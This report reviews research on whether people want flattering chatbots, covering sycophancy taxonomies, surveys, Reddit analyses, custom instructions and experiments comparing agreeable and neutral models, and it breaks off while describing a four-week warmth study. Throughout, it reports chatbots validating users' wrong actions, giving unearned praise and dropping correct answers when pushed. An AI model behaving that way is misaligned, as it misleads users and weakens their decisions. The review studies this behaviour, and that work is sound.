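# Market demand for AI systems that deliberately flatter their users

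## What counts as a flattering chatbot, and as demand for one?

Sycophancy, in research on artificial intelligence, is a system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. These systems are mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies to what people type. Academic interest in sycophancy began to rise in 2024, according to *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026). A wider public heard of it in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot "noticeably more sycophantic" (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The press has since used blunter terms, as in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

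Chatbots do seem to flatter their users. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent sixty opening messages, each from a person leaning one way on some decision, to 102 models from 17 companies. On average across the sixty messages, every model offered more considerations for the person's leaning than against it. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers, and 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses.

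Very few chatbots are openly sold as flatterers. The App Store's *Flatter AI* page advertises a "personal hype bot" for $0.99 a month. Neither that app nor a similar one, on the App Store's *Compliments AI* page, has enough ratings for the store to display an overview. People may not want flattery, contrary to what specialists think, or they may already get enough of it from ordinary chatbots that aren't marketed as flatterers. Choosing between these explanations depends a good deal on what counts as flattery and what counts as wanting it.

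### The forms of sycophancy

The most important words in the definition are "more than the facts or the user's interests warrant". A chatbot that confirms a correct sum is not flattering the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, included this condition in their measurements. They had a language model first label each user's claim (valid, invalid, contested, a matter of values and so on) and then rate the chatbot's reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A reply counted against the chatbot only if it failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. The same condition applies to demand, so a user who enjoys hearing that she is right, when she is right, has not shown a taste for sycophancy.

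The simplest form of flattery is agreeing with a false claim, which anyone can check, but many questions people ask chatbots have no checkable answer. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines personal advice and describes two further forms, one of which is validating what the user did. In one example, a poster on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. A human reply said the poster was in the wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". On average, the eight models tested said the poster was not in the wrong in 42% of the cases where the forum had decided the opposite.

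The other is accepting the user's framing. When a longboarder who had taken some bad falls and nearly been hit by a car asked how to become more fearless, a human answered that fear is a valuable friend, while GPT-4o gave strategies for becoming more fearless. Models accepted the premise of a question in 90% of their replies, compared with 60% for people, and offered emotional validation in 76%, compared with 22%. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that 11 of the most advanced models at the time of the study affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. These comparisons show that chatbots are gentler than human advisers, but not whether they are too gentle. Cheng, Yu and colleagues do not treat the human answers to open-ended questions as the correct ones.

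Then there is praise. Unearned praise is what this report means by flattery, as distinct from agreement with the user's claims.

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the reply is about the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether the sycophancy is explicit or implicit. The numbers in brackets show how many papers dealt with each kind; some papers dealt with several.

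| What the reply is about | Explicit form | Implicit form |
|---|---|---|
| Position: checkable claims | Drops a correct answer for the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) |
| Position: opinions and values | Adopts or endorses the user's view (30) | Picks evidence or framing that favours the user's leaning (16) |
| Person: abilities and character | Praises the user or the user's work (12) | Defers, or lowers the standard (1) |
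| Person: emotions | Endorses feelings, warranted or not (11) | Comforts, and leaves out unwelcome feedback (5) |

Flattery in the everyday sense is one category, and only 12 of the 70 papers studied it. Most of the research concerns chatbots that give way on facts. Fortune (2026) points out that few people go to a chatbot for wrong information, though they may appreciate one that makes them feel better about a wrong choice. Evidence about one category therefore does not automatically apply to another.

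Specialists also disagree about where the boundaries lie. Ye and colleagues asked their 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise scored 1.74. Behaviours that favour the user's position scored about the same whether explicit or implicit, but implicit deference to the person, through softened feedback or a matching tone, averaged only 0.14, close to neutral. The averages were stable, but individual researchers differed widely. Agreement between single raters was 0.18, on a measure where 1 would mean they all agreed. This disagreement carries over to tests. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on one benchmark, which scores how readily a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, but as the least sycophantic on the benchmark of Cheng, Yu and colleagues, which is built on personal advice.

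*AI Sycophancy*, by LaMontagne, describes a project by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that uses a simpler division, between "numerical" and "verbal" sycophancy. In numerical sycophancy, the chatbot moves its answer away from the facts and towards the user's belief. Verbal sycophancy lies in how the chatbot expresses the answer, through compliments, reassurance and tone. Suppose a man believes his flat is worth $500,000 and the evidence points to $420,000. A chatbot that replies only "$480,000" is numerically sycophantic. One that replies "$420,000, and you have clearly researched this brilliantly" is verbally sycophantic, assuming he has not. The group plans to have people use chatbots tuned to different levels of sycophancy and measure how far their opinions shift.

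Some evidence suggests that what a chatbot says influences people more than how it says it. Cinoo Lee, who co-wrote the 2026 study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, told reporters that the team had kept the content of replies the same but made the delivery more neutral, and that "it made no difference" to the results, according to Fortune. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's eventual decisions better than agreement did, and flattery predicted them worst. However, both findings concern how sycophancy affects people rather than which parts of it they want, and they might well want the part that affects them least.

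*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello et al., 2026) offers a first hint about whether people want a flattering chatbot. Participants read conversations between a chatbot and somebody else. Those who saw more excessive flattery and eagerness to please were less inclined to use the chatbot themselves (correlations of −0.18 and −0.23 in two samples), while those who saw more enthusiasm were more inclined to (0.29 and 0.32). Uncritical agreement made almost no difference. People may recognize flattery more easily when it is aimed at someone else, so these figures may overstate how much it puts off the person who receives it.

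### Intended or not, announced or not

The older meaning of "sycophant" includes a motive. The word goes back to a Greek compound of "fig" and "to show", and it came to stand for calculated insincerity in pursuit of personal gain (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*). *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes human sycophancy as deliberate, whereas AI sycophancy emerges from a system's design, training data and training objectives. Any motive behind a chatbot's flattery therefore belongs to the firm.

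A chatbot can learn to flatter during training without anyone having decided that it should. A developer starts with a model that can already continue a text and shows it examples of good replies. The model then writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores depend on several things, including correctness, safety and whether people like the reply. To measure what people like, developers collect preference data, which record which of several responses people preferred. OpenAI has also used ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. If people favour agreeable replies a little too often, the model learns to be too agreeable. In a survey of researchers by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% agreed that training on preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy, although Bhattacharjee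 and colleagues found only a weak tendency to favour validation in three preference datasets.

Before releasing a new version, a firm may run an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to some randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with that of users still on the old one. Because users are assigned at random, any difference beyond ordinary random variation must come from the version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of usage. An A/B test measures the combined effect of all the changes in the new version on whatever the firm has chosen to count, for as long as the trial lasts. The firm cannot tell from it which change users liked, or whether they would still like it a year later.

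Flattery by design is easy to produce. Conlon and Schwardmann made a chatbot more sycophantic by adding an instruction to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning. The share of considerations in its conversations that supported that leaning rose from 62% to 77%. None of the 102 models on the market was as sycophantic. Firms could therefore supply more flattery than they do, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes efforts to make the model less sycophantic. Some cases fall between deliberate flattery and flattery as a by-product. If a firm notices that the more agreeable version is winning its A/B tests and releases it for that reason, it did not set out to flatter anyone, but the flattery is not entirely a by-product either.

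This report calls a flattering chatbot "openly flattering" if its seller tells buyers that it will praise or agree with them regardless of merit. Flatter AI comes close, since its App Store page lists an "Adjustable Praise Level" among the features, and a customer who has turned up the praise can hardly take it as an honest judgment. ComplimentAI is a doubtful case because its App Store page offers a "digital cheerleader" but promises that the compliments are "genuine". Sellers of ordinary chatbots do not tell buyers to expect unearned praise.

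### Five measures of demand

Economists distinguish stated preference, what people say they want, from revealed preference, what their choices, payments or continued use suggest they want. Evidence of either kind depends on what the flattering chatbot is compared with. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one and, in two of their studies, also with one that challenged the user. Someone who prefers the agreeing chatbot to the challenging one may simply dislike arguments. The same person may be content with default agreeableness, the level an ordinary chatbot shows unasked, and not want more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already be near the point where users want no more sycophancy, because their participants liked the extra-sycophantic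 version slightly less than the ordinary one. They add that this does not show a dislike of sycophancy as such.

Five kinds of evidence bear on demand. They run here from the weakest commitment to the strongest:

1. Survey answers. These cost the respondent nothing, and honesty is the respectable thing to ask for.
2. Written instructions, such as "don't flatter me" or "be encouraging". The user has to live with the result, though a few keystrokes will undo it.
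3. Blind choice, between chatbots whose style nobody has named to the person choosing. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants after each conversation whether they wanted the same chatbot again or a different one, and acted on the answer for a random 1% of them, so that it paid to answer sincerely.
4. Continued use, over weeks or months, which takes up time and attention.
5. Payment for a labelled product, which takes money and also an admission, if only to oneself, of what one is buying.

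Evidence of demand for flattery does not become clearer as users commit more to a chatbot. A blind choice shows that someone liked a reply, but the reason may have been its clarity. People may keep using a chatbot because it is accurate, cheap or already open on the screen. Whether they pay for one labelled as a flatterer depends on the label and the alternatives as well as the flattery. Someone who wants a lot of praise has no reason to spend even $0.99 a month if a free chatbot already provides enough. Low sales of such products are therefore weak evidence that people do not want flattery, and somewhat better evidence that they do not want it under that label, at that price, given the alternatives.

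Marta, an invented user, is planning to open a bakery. In a survey, she sincerely says she prefers honest feedback to kind feedback. In her chatbot's settings, she tells it to be hard on her figures and easy on her prose, so she forbids flattery about one and asks for it about the other. When shown two unlabelled replies to her business plan, she picks the one that calls the plan promising over the one that questions the rent. Two months later she still uses the chatbot that wrote it, but mainly because her old drafts are stored there, so her continued use is weak evidence for or against demand for flattery. She then ignores an advertisement for an app that will praise her plan whatever is in it, because such praise can't help her decide whether to sign the lease. Marta could do all this without lying or being confused, because she wants a sound plan and also enjoys hearing that her plan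 is sound. Each measure reflects a different mix of these two desires.

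## What do people say they want, and what do they ask chatbots for?

People asked to describe a good chatbot most often say it should tell the truth. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. The survey asked them to imagine instructing an AI and to describe "what characteristics, personality traits or features you believe the AI should consistently exhibit". One of the researchers sorted the answers, which averaged 40 words, using a list of human values. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them. The next most common requests were friendliness (23%), usefulness (22%) and politeness (22%). No answers went into the category "social recognition", which is about the closest thing on the list to praise.

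Most of the people who asked for truth were talking about facts, though. They used words such as "factual" and "accurate", and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suspect that many were fed up with chatbots making things up. Someone who wants correct dates from a chatbot can also want it to admire her poem. A few respondents came closer to rejecting flattery by asking for the truth even if "it hurts". Others wanted nearly the opposite. One asked the chatbot to "validate why I may feel certain ways", and another thought that "a false compassion would go a long way". The researcher classified requests like these under human-likeness or friendliness, so the zero for social recognition does not mean that nobody wanted validation.

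The percentages are also rough. A second person independently sorted a tenth of the answers, and the two sorters agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The answers date from before the ChatGPT update of spring 2025, so few respondents would have had sycophancy in mind. People who want the truth also may not recognize it. The respondents chatted with several models and chose between their replies. In a sample of 50 of these conversations, the researchers found two in which the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes.

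More recent surveys do record complaints about sycophancy. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews that Claude, the company's chatbot, conducted with 80,508 of its users in December 2025. One question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The answers fell into nine groups, such as better work, more free time and learning, and none was about praise. Claude then asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". In response, 10.8% worried that AI is too agreeable, 26.7% that it is unreliable and 11.7% that it is too restricted. People named 2.3 worries on average. One American said that Claude had reinforced "my inaccurate view of the 'problems' I perceived in my family".

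The interviewees were volunteers who already liked Claude enough to use it. Some of them valued that a chatbot does not judge, which is hard to separate from validation. A Brazilian office worker found it easier to learn "without being judged—just friendly feedback". The interview does not show whether that feedback was accurate.

In May 2026, Rainie and Husser (2026) asked about agreement directly in a survey for *The Rise of AI Companions*, which covered 1,000 American adults who used AI for emotional or social purposes. Given a list of endings to the question "Does AI ever seem to...", 35% ticked "Agree with you too much", the most popular ending, and 38% ticked none. That 35% is over three times the share of Claude users who raised the subject, but ticking a box is easier than thinking of the worry oneself, and the two samples differ in other ways.

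People who think AI agrees with them too much do not necessarily stop using it. In the same survey, 39% of daily users said that AI agreed with them too much, compared with 23% of those who used it only a few times a year, though daily users have had more chances to notice. Rainie and Husser also found that 55% of respondents agreed that AI "validates my feelings", and 19% disagreed. They did not ask whether people welcomed this, but at least one respondent seemed to. In a comment that appears in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *From the 2026 survey*, this person called AI better than a real person because it "uses words that uplift me".

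None of these surveys made people choose between honesty and flattery, and no poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done so. Nearly everyone will say they prefer honesty, so a useful poll would have to measure how many people would accept a colder chatbot in exchange for a franker one.

### Support from friends and support from chatbots

People might want praise, but not from a machine. In the first study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 228 people described a personal situation they would like advice on. Some, chosen at random, then rated how important it would be to receive four kinds of support from a particular person close to them. The rest rated the same four kinds of support from an AI system.

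In a second study, 391 other people talked through a situation with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one, and rated how much of each kind of support it had given them. The table shows both results as *d*, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Kind of support | How much more people wanted it from someone close than from AI | How much more of it the sycophantic chatbot gave than the neutral one |
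|---|---|---|
| Emotional: understanding and care | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem: validation and recognition of strengths | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty: confidence and clarity about next steps | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational: practical advice and new perspectives | −0.04 (no clear difference) | 0.07 (no clear difference) |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.77 would mean that about 78% of the people rating a friend cared more about emotional support than the average person rating an AI. So people look to friends more than to AI for comfort and recognition, but want practical advice about equally from both. Yet a sycophantic chatbot provides more comfort and recognition than a neutral one, and no more practical advice.

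This is the best evidence that people do not go to chatbots for validation, but it shows only that people rated recognition from an AI as less important than recognition from a friend. They may still have thought it fairly important. Esteem support also includes earned praise, which is not flattery. And people may be poor at predicting what they will enjoy. When the same researchers let another group try three unlabeled chatbots, a majority chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

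### What users tell each other about flattery

Survey respondents may never have thought about chatbot flattery before being asked, but people on internet forums bring it up themselves. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. They used software to extract phrases from academic papers about sycophancy, kept the 73 closest in meaning to "sycophancy", and searched the forum for each. They found 3,600 posts from July to December 2025, with 140,416 comments, by 54,014 users. They read part of this material closely to identify themes, then used word lists to estimate how common each theme was.

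Prompts or instructions for making ChatGPT less sycophantic came up in 7.97% of the discussions. Some users told it to challenge faulty reasoning. Others asked it what they were overlooking, or phrased their questions to hide which answer they hoped for. One tip was to tell ChatGPT what to do instead of what to avoid. One user had learned to skim past the compliments, and others switched to a different chatbot. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) gives the same 7.97% for Reddit discussions, so it should not count as a second, independent finding. It also quotes a user who was pleased that new instructions had reduced the flattery "to a tolerable level", which suggests that this user would tolerate some flattery.

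Other users defended validation, though many knew that some people called it sycophancy. Some compared it to the unconditional acceptance that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers recommended. When one person expressed concern about a divorcing woman whom ChatGPT had only ever flattered, another replied that this was apparently what she needed. Noshin and colleagues found such views among people who were dealing with trauma, had low self-esteem or had few others to turn to. Some said that validation had helped them recognize abuse, and a few credited it with saving their lives.

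The researchers counted 9.96% of discussions as expressing positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46% as expressing negative ones. These figures are not reliable evidence of an even split, because the count relies on a dictionary that marks words as positive or negative, and complaints about flattery tend to be full of positive words. For example, "It calls every idea I have brilliant" could easily be counted as positive.

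The sample probably contains too many complainers. The search terms included "sycophantic", "uncritical" and "ingratiation", words that people who like a chatbot's manner seldom use to describe it. They also included "empathy", "friendliness" and "praise", which would catch some contented users, and "letter", "press" and "somewhat", which would catch almost anything. Annoyed users may post to look for a fix, while satisfied users have little reason to post. The researchers acknowledge that Reddit's users are also younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the public. The 8% is a share of these unrepresentative conversations, so it can't be read as the share of ChatGPT's users who want less flattery. There is no matching figure for discussions about how to get more.

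### What users write in their instructions

Most large chatbots let users write custom instructions that apply to every conversation, but most people don't write any. In Rainie and Husser's sample, 28% had given their chatbot instructions about how to treat or respond to them, and 55% had not customized it in any of the ways listed. Among daily users, 44% had given such instructions, compared with 4% of those who used AI a few times a year. Rainie and Husser did not ask what the instructions were.

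For *Epistemic Alignment*, Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched four Reddit forums for posts about customizing ChatGPT or Claude and found 128 instructions that users had shared in the replies. None mentioned sycophancy by name, but many tried to prevent it. One stated that the AI "will not affirm the Users' messages without existing or stated justification". Another asked it to "have interesting opinions (that don't have to be the same as mine)".

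The study may show that users want less sycophancy, but it can't show that they hardly ever want more. Clark and colleagues sorted the instructions by ten problems that people have in getting knowledge from a chatbot. Minimizing sycophancy was one of the ten, but there was no category for wanting more warmth or praise. People who share their instructions on Reddit may also be prouder of "challenge my reasoning" than of "tell me I'm doing well". And the most common idea behind the instructions was that the chatbot had bad habits the user had to suppress, so anyone who was happy with those habits had no reason to write any.

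People who want company or comfort from a chatbot make different requests from people who want knowledge, but they don't simply ask for praise. *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) describes people who built their own chatbots for emotional support and wanted candid, emotionally intense replies more than mere encouragement. One participant recreated a roommate after an argument and specified that the chatbot should be "particularly argumentative and disrespectful". *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), however, cites research on people who used ChatGPT for mental health support, some of whom asked it to display strong emotions such as love. A request for a chatbot to express love is hard to classify as a request for praise or agreement, but it does ask for warmth that the facts do not warrant.

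Nobody seems to have published a count, from a representative set of chat logs, of how many people ask for harsh honesty and how many ask for praise. Such a count would settle the matter. *Offscript* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to how people use custom instructions, and it draws on Reddit examples that Clark and colleagues collected. The chatbot companies have the logs. Anthropic took a sample of Claude conversations from March and April 2026, about 639,000 of them from different users, and used an automatic classifier to find those in which people wanted personal guidance. A similar classifier could presumably find requests such as "be brutal" and "say something nice".

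### Does silence mean that people don't want flattery?

Even if such a count found few requests for praise, that would not show that few people want it, because people rarely ask for what they already have. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured how often a recent OpenAI model agreed with opinions that users had stated. On one test, it agreed 71.7% of the time with no special instructions, 54.8% when told to put accuracy before agreement, and 89.5% when told to agree and validate. The ordinary chatbot was about halfway between an assistant that tries to be objective and an outright flatterer, so someone who likes that level of agreement doesn't need to ask for it.

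An invented example shows how badly a count of requests can mislead. On a scale of agreeableness from 0 to 10, 15 of 100 users want a chatbot at level 3, 80 want level 6 and 5 want level 9. Because writing an instruction takes effort, users do it only if the chatbot is at least two points from the level they want. If the chatbot is set at 6, 15 users ask for less agreeableness and 5 ask for more, so a researcher reading the logs would report that requests run three to one against flattery. If the company then lowers the setting to 3 and users' preferences stay the same, the 15 stop asking and the other 85 all ask for more.

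So requests show who is unhappy with the current setting and which way they want it changed. They provide very little information about the people in the middle, who may be most of the market. The setting also changes over time. Anthropic found that in conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. If the example is roughly right, requests for warmth should become more common as chatbots become less agreeable, and Noshin and colleagues did see users complain when ChatGPT was cold.

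The lack of requests for praise may not mean a lack of demand for it. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's survey, 22% of people asked for politeness, which surprised the researchers because chatbots are already polite. Perhaps people don't ask for praise too because they want it less, but "tell me I'm clever" is also a less respectable request than politeness. People may also ask for praise in other words. "Be supportive" and "be encouraging" could each mean honest kindness or flattery, depending on whether the user's work is any good, and a count based on words like "praise" would not include either. ChatGPT users can also change how it responds without writing anything, by choosing a ready-made personality.

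People may also not ask for praise because asking could spoil it. Marta, the would-be baker, ignored an app that would praise any plan, and praise she had requested from her own chatbot would be no more useful to her, though she could still be delighted to get it unasked. A low number of requests for praise would therefore be a poor measure of how much people enjoy chatbots that are agreeable by default. It would be a better measure of demand for an openly flattering chatbot, because anyone who buys one has in effect asked for the praise.

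## Do people choose the more flattering chatbot when it carries no label?

Four teams reported experiments in 2026 that tested whether people enjoy agreement they have not asked for. Participants used chatbots that differed in how readily they agreed, without being told about the difference, and then said how much they liked them or which they would use again. Two teams found that people favoured the more sycophantic chatbot. The other two made an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic than usual and found that people liked it no better, or slightly less. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams compared their sycophantic chatbots with very different alternatives.

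### Approval against disapproval

Cheng and colleagues tested a flattering chatbot against the harshest alternative. In the most lifelike of their three experiments, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Without telling participants, the researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Each participant used only one version, so nobody compared the two directly.

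In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum where posters ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had blamed the poster in all four disputes, and GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that agreed with either GPT-4o or the forum. One experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and the other varied whether the researchers said it came from a person or an AI.

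The table shows how much higher people rated the sycophantic version, in points on scales that ran up to 7.

| What people rated | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
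| Likelihood of using it again | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

The result in the bottom row comes closest to measuring demand. In the live chat, people's ratings of how likely they were to return were 13% higher after talking to the sycophantic version. But those ratings only reflect what people said they would do, with nothing at stake, and each person had talked to only one chatbot.

The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do. Unlike any commercial chatbot, the version it was compared with was designed to find its users morally unacceptable. So the experiment shows that people prefer something like an ordinary chatbot to one that condemns them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and add that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval.

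Many participants also seem not to have realized that the chatbot would have taken their side whether or not they were right. They called the sycophantic version "objective" and "fair", and mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the disapproving one. People who believe an impartial chatbot has agreed with them will naturally rate its answer highly. Their ratings show that they like being right, but not that they want to be told so even when they're wrong.

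People said they were more likely to return to the source of a reply when a label led them to think a person had written it. The increase was 0.67 points, compared with 0.96 points when the reply took their side. Nobody in these experiments saw a label saying that a reply was flattering.

### Agreement against neutrality

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim and colleagues used milder alternatives and asked people to choose between the chatbots. In their fifth study, 500 American participants each described a personal situation they wanted advice on, then had three exchanges with each of three chatbots, which they knew only as Models A, B and C. One chatbot agreed with them, one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned their reasoning. All three ran on GPT-4o, with the same instructions about tone and format.

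When asked which of the three chatbots they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Neither the topic nor the order in which people met the chatbots made a clear difference. The statistical test that Ibrahim and colleagues report implies that the other two chatbots got about 25% and 20%, but it doesn't show which got which.

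The sycophantic chatbot was more than twice as popular as either rival, but only a small majority of the 500 participants (54.6%) preferred it. That result is compatible with a true share between about 50% and 59%. Close to half of the participants preferred a chatbot that withheld its approval or argued with them.

Participants also gave reasons for their choices. Those who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot tended to praise its objectivity.

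People in this study enjoyed feeling understood, but they do not seem to have mistaken agreement for better advice, whereas participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues may have. It is hard to say how much of this enjoyment is a taste for sycophancy, because it is reasonable to want to feel understood by anyone who gives advice, and a chatbot could show that it has understood a problem without approving of what the user did about it.

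None of the three was an ordinary chatbot. GPT-4o wrote the neutral chatbot's replies, and a second pass removed any validating or affirming language. This made the neutral chatbot less agreeable than the ones people use every day. The fact that it lost shows that people would miss agreeableness if a company removed it all, but it doesn't show that they would welcome more than chatbots already offer.

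### More agreement than usual

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people would welcome more sycophancy by comparing their extra-sycophantic chatbot with one about as sycophantic as the average model on the market. The 1,510 American participants each faced ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger, how much to invest in shares, or how much tax somebody owes. Before six or seven of the ten, they discussed the decision with a chatbot for up to four minutes, and every participant used both versions.

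The table shows how extra sycophancy affected participants' ratings of the chatbot and whether they wanted to use it again. For comparison, it also shows the effect of replacing GPT-4o with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The researchers randomized both the sycophancy and the model.

| Measure | Average | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
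| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

The effects of sycophancy are all negative and tiny, and the last could be due to chance (p < 0.10). A firm that wanted people to come back would have done far better to improve the model. Given the experiment's margin of error, the true effect on wanting the same chatbot again probably lies between a loss of about 3 percentage points and a gain of about 0.1. So any hidden preference for more sycophancy in this setting was too small to matter.

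The extra-sycophantic chatbot also mentioned fewer facts and, when a question had a right answer, gave it less often. Participants may have liked the added agreement and disliked the missing facts, with the two effects roughly cancelling out. The fall in usefulness was about twice the fall in enjoyment, which fits this explanation. Separating the two effects may not matter much for demand, though, because a chatbot that mainly tells people what supports their view will usually leave out information they could have used.

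In one experiment, Naveed and Fain had 200 Americans discuss with a chatbot whether social media companies should moderate content more strongly, whether a four-day week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. These were the default, an "objective" version that put accuracy first, a "soft-sycophantic" version that led with agreement and raised any concerns gently, and a "hard-sycophantic" version that never told users they were wrong.

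The researchers also ran all four versions through standard tests. The table shows results from two of these alongside participants' ratings on five-point scales, given as differences from the default. The ratings for the two sycophantic versions come from subtracting one published difference from another.

| Version | Accepted the user's framing | Gave the right answer after repeated pushback | Respect, compared with default | Satisfaction, compared with default |
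|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 82% | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Default | 50% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 59% | 45% | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 72% | 9% | +0.03 | −0.12 |

Participants clearly liked the objective version least. They also trusted it 0.52 points less than the default, although it was the most reliable of the four under pressure. The two sycophantic versions did about as well as the default, with no statistically significant differences among the three. Participants tolerated a chatbot that would abandon almost any correct answer if pressed, but they had little chance to discover this while chatting about plastic bags.

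With only about fifty people per version, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a real difference of a quarter of a point. Satisfaction ratings also had little room to rise, because the default averaged 4.41 out of 5. But these limits probably don't fully explain the result, because Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had a much larger sample and ratings that averaged about 3.5, and it also found no sign that extra sycophancy appealed to people.

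The default version may also have been so flattering already that instructions to flatter people could add little. Naveed and Fain tested whether a model gives warmer feedback on a piece of work when the user says "I really like" it. The default version did so in 95% of comparisons, the soft-sycophantic version in 92% and the hard-sycophantic version in 90%.

### A curve that rises and then levels off

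All four sets of results fit a single curve showing how much the average user likes a chatbot at each level of agreeableness. The curve rises until the satiation point, beyond which more agreeableness no longer pleases the user. An experiment that compares two chatbots measures only the difference in height between two points on this curve. People can therefore show a strong preference for sycophancy in one experiment and none in another, even if their tastes haven't changed.

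```
liked more |                        ____________________
           |                      /   |            |
           |                    /  default   more than default
           |                  /
           |                /  neutral
           |              /
           |            /  challenging
           |          /
liked less |        /  disapproving
           +---------------------------------------------
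             less agreeable             more agreeable
```

The sketch gives a rough order, not measured distances. In particular, Ibrahim and colleagues' results do not show whether people liked the neutral chatbot better than the challenging one. Each comparison fits on the curve as follows.

| Experiment | Less agreeable chatbot | More agreeable chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproving, at the far left | About the default | More agreeable one rated higher |
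| Ibrahim and colleagues, fifth study | Challenging and neutral, both below the default | Told to agree, so probably at or above the default | More agreeable one chosen by 54.6% |
| Naveed and Fain | Objective, below the default | Default | More agreeable one rated higher |
| Naveed and Fain | Default | Soft- and hard-sycophantic, above the default | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | Well above the default | More agreeable one rated very slightly lower |

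The evidence on agreement suggests that the curve after the satiation point looks more like a plateau than a hill. Naveed and Fain's objective version agreed with users' stated opinions less often than the default did, and their hard-sycophantic version agreed more often by about the same amount. If satisfaction peaked at the default and fell symmetrically on either side, people would have disliked the two versions about equally. Satisfaction was 0.64 points lower with the objective version but only 0.12 points lower with the hard-sycophantic one, so people notice when a chatbot is less agreeable than they are used to but hardly seem to notice when it is more agreeable.

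There is better evidence that appeal rises and then falls with warmth, which is related to agreement but distinct from it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied what they call relationship-seeking, which means joking, expressing emotion, claiming to have had experiences and showing an interest in the user. They controlled it by directly adjusting the model's internal activity, which let them vary its strength in small steps and was harder for users to override than a written instruction. They made five versions, from coldest (−1) to warmest (+1), and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

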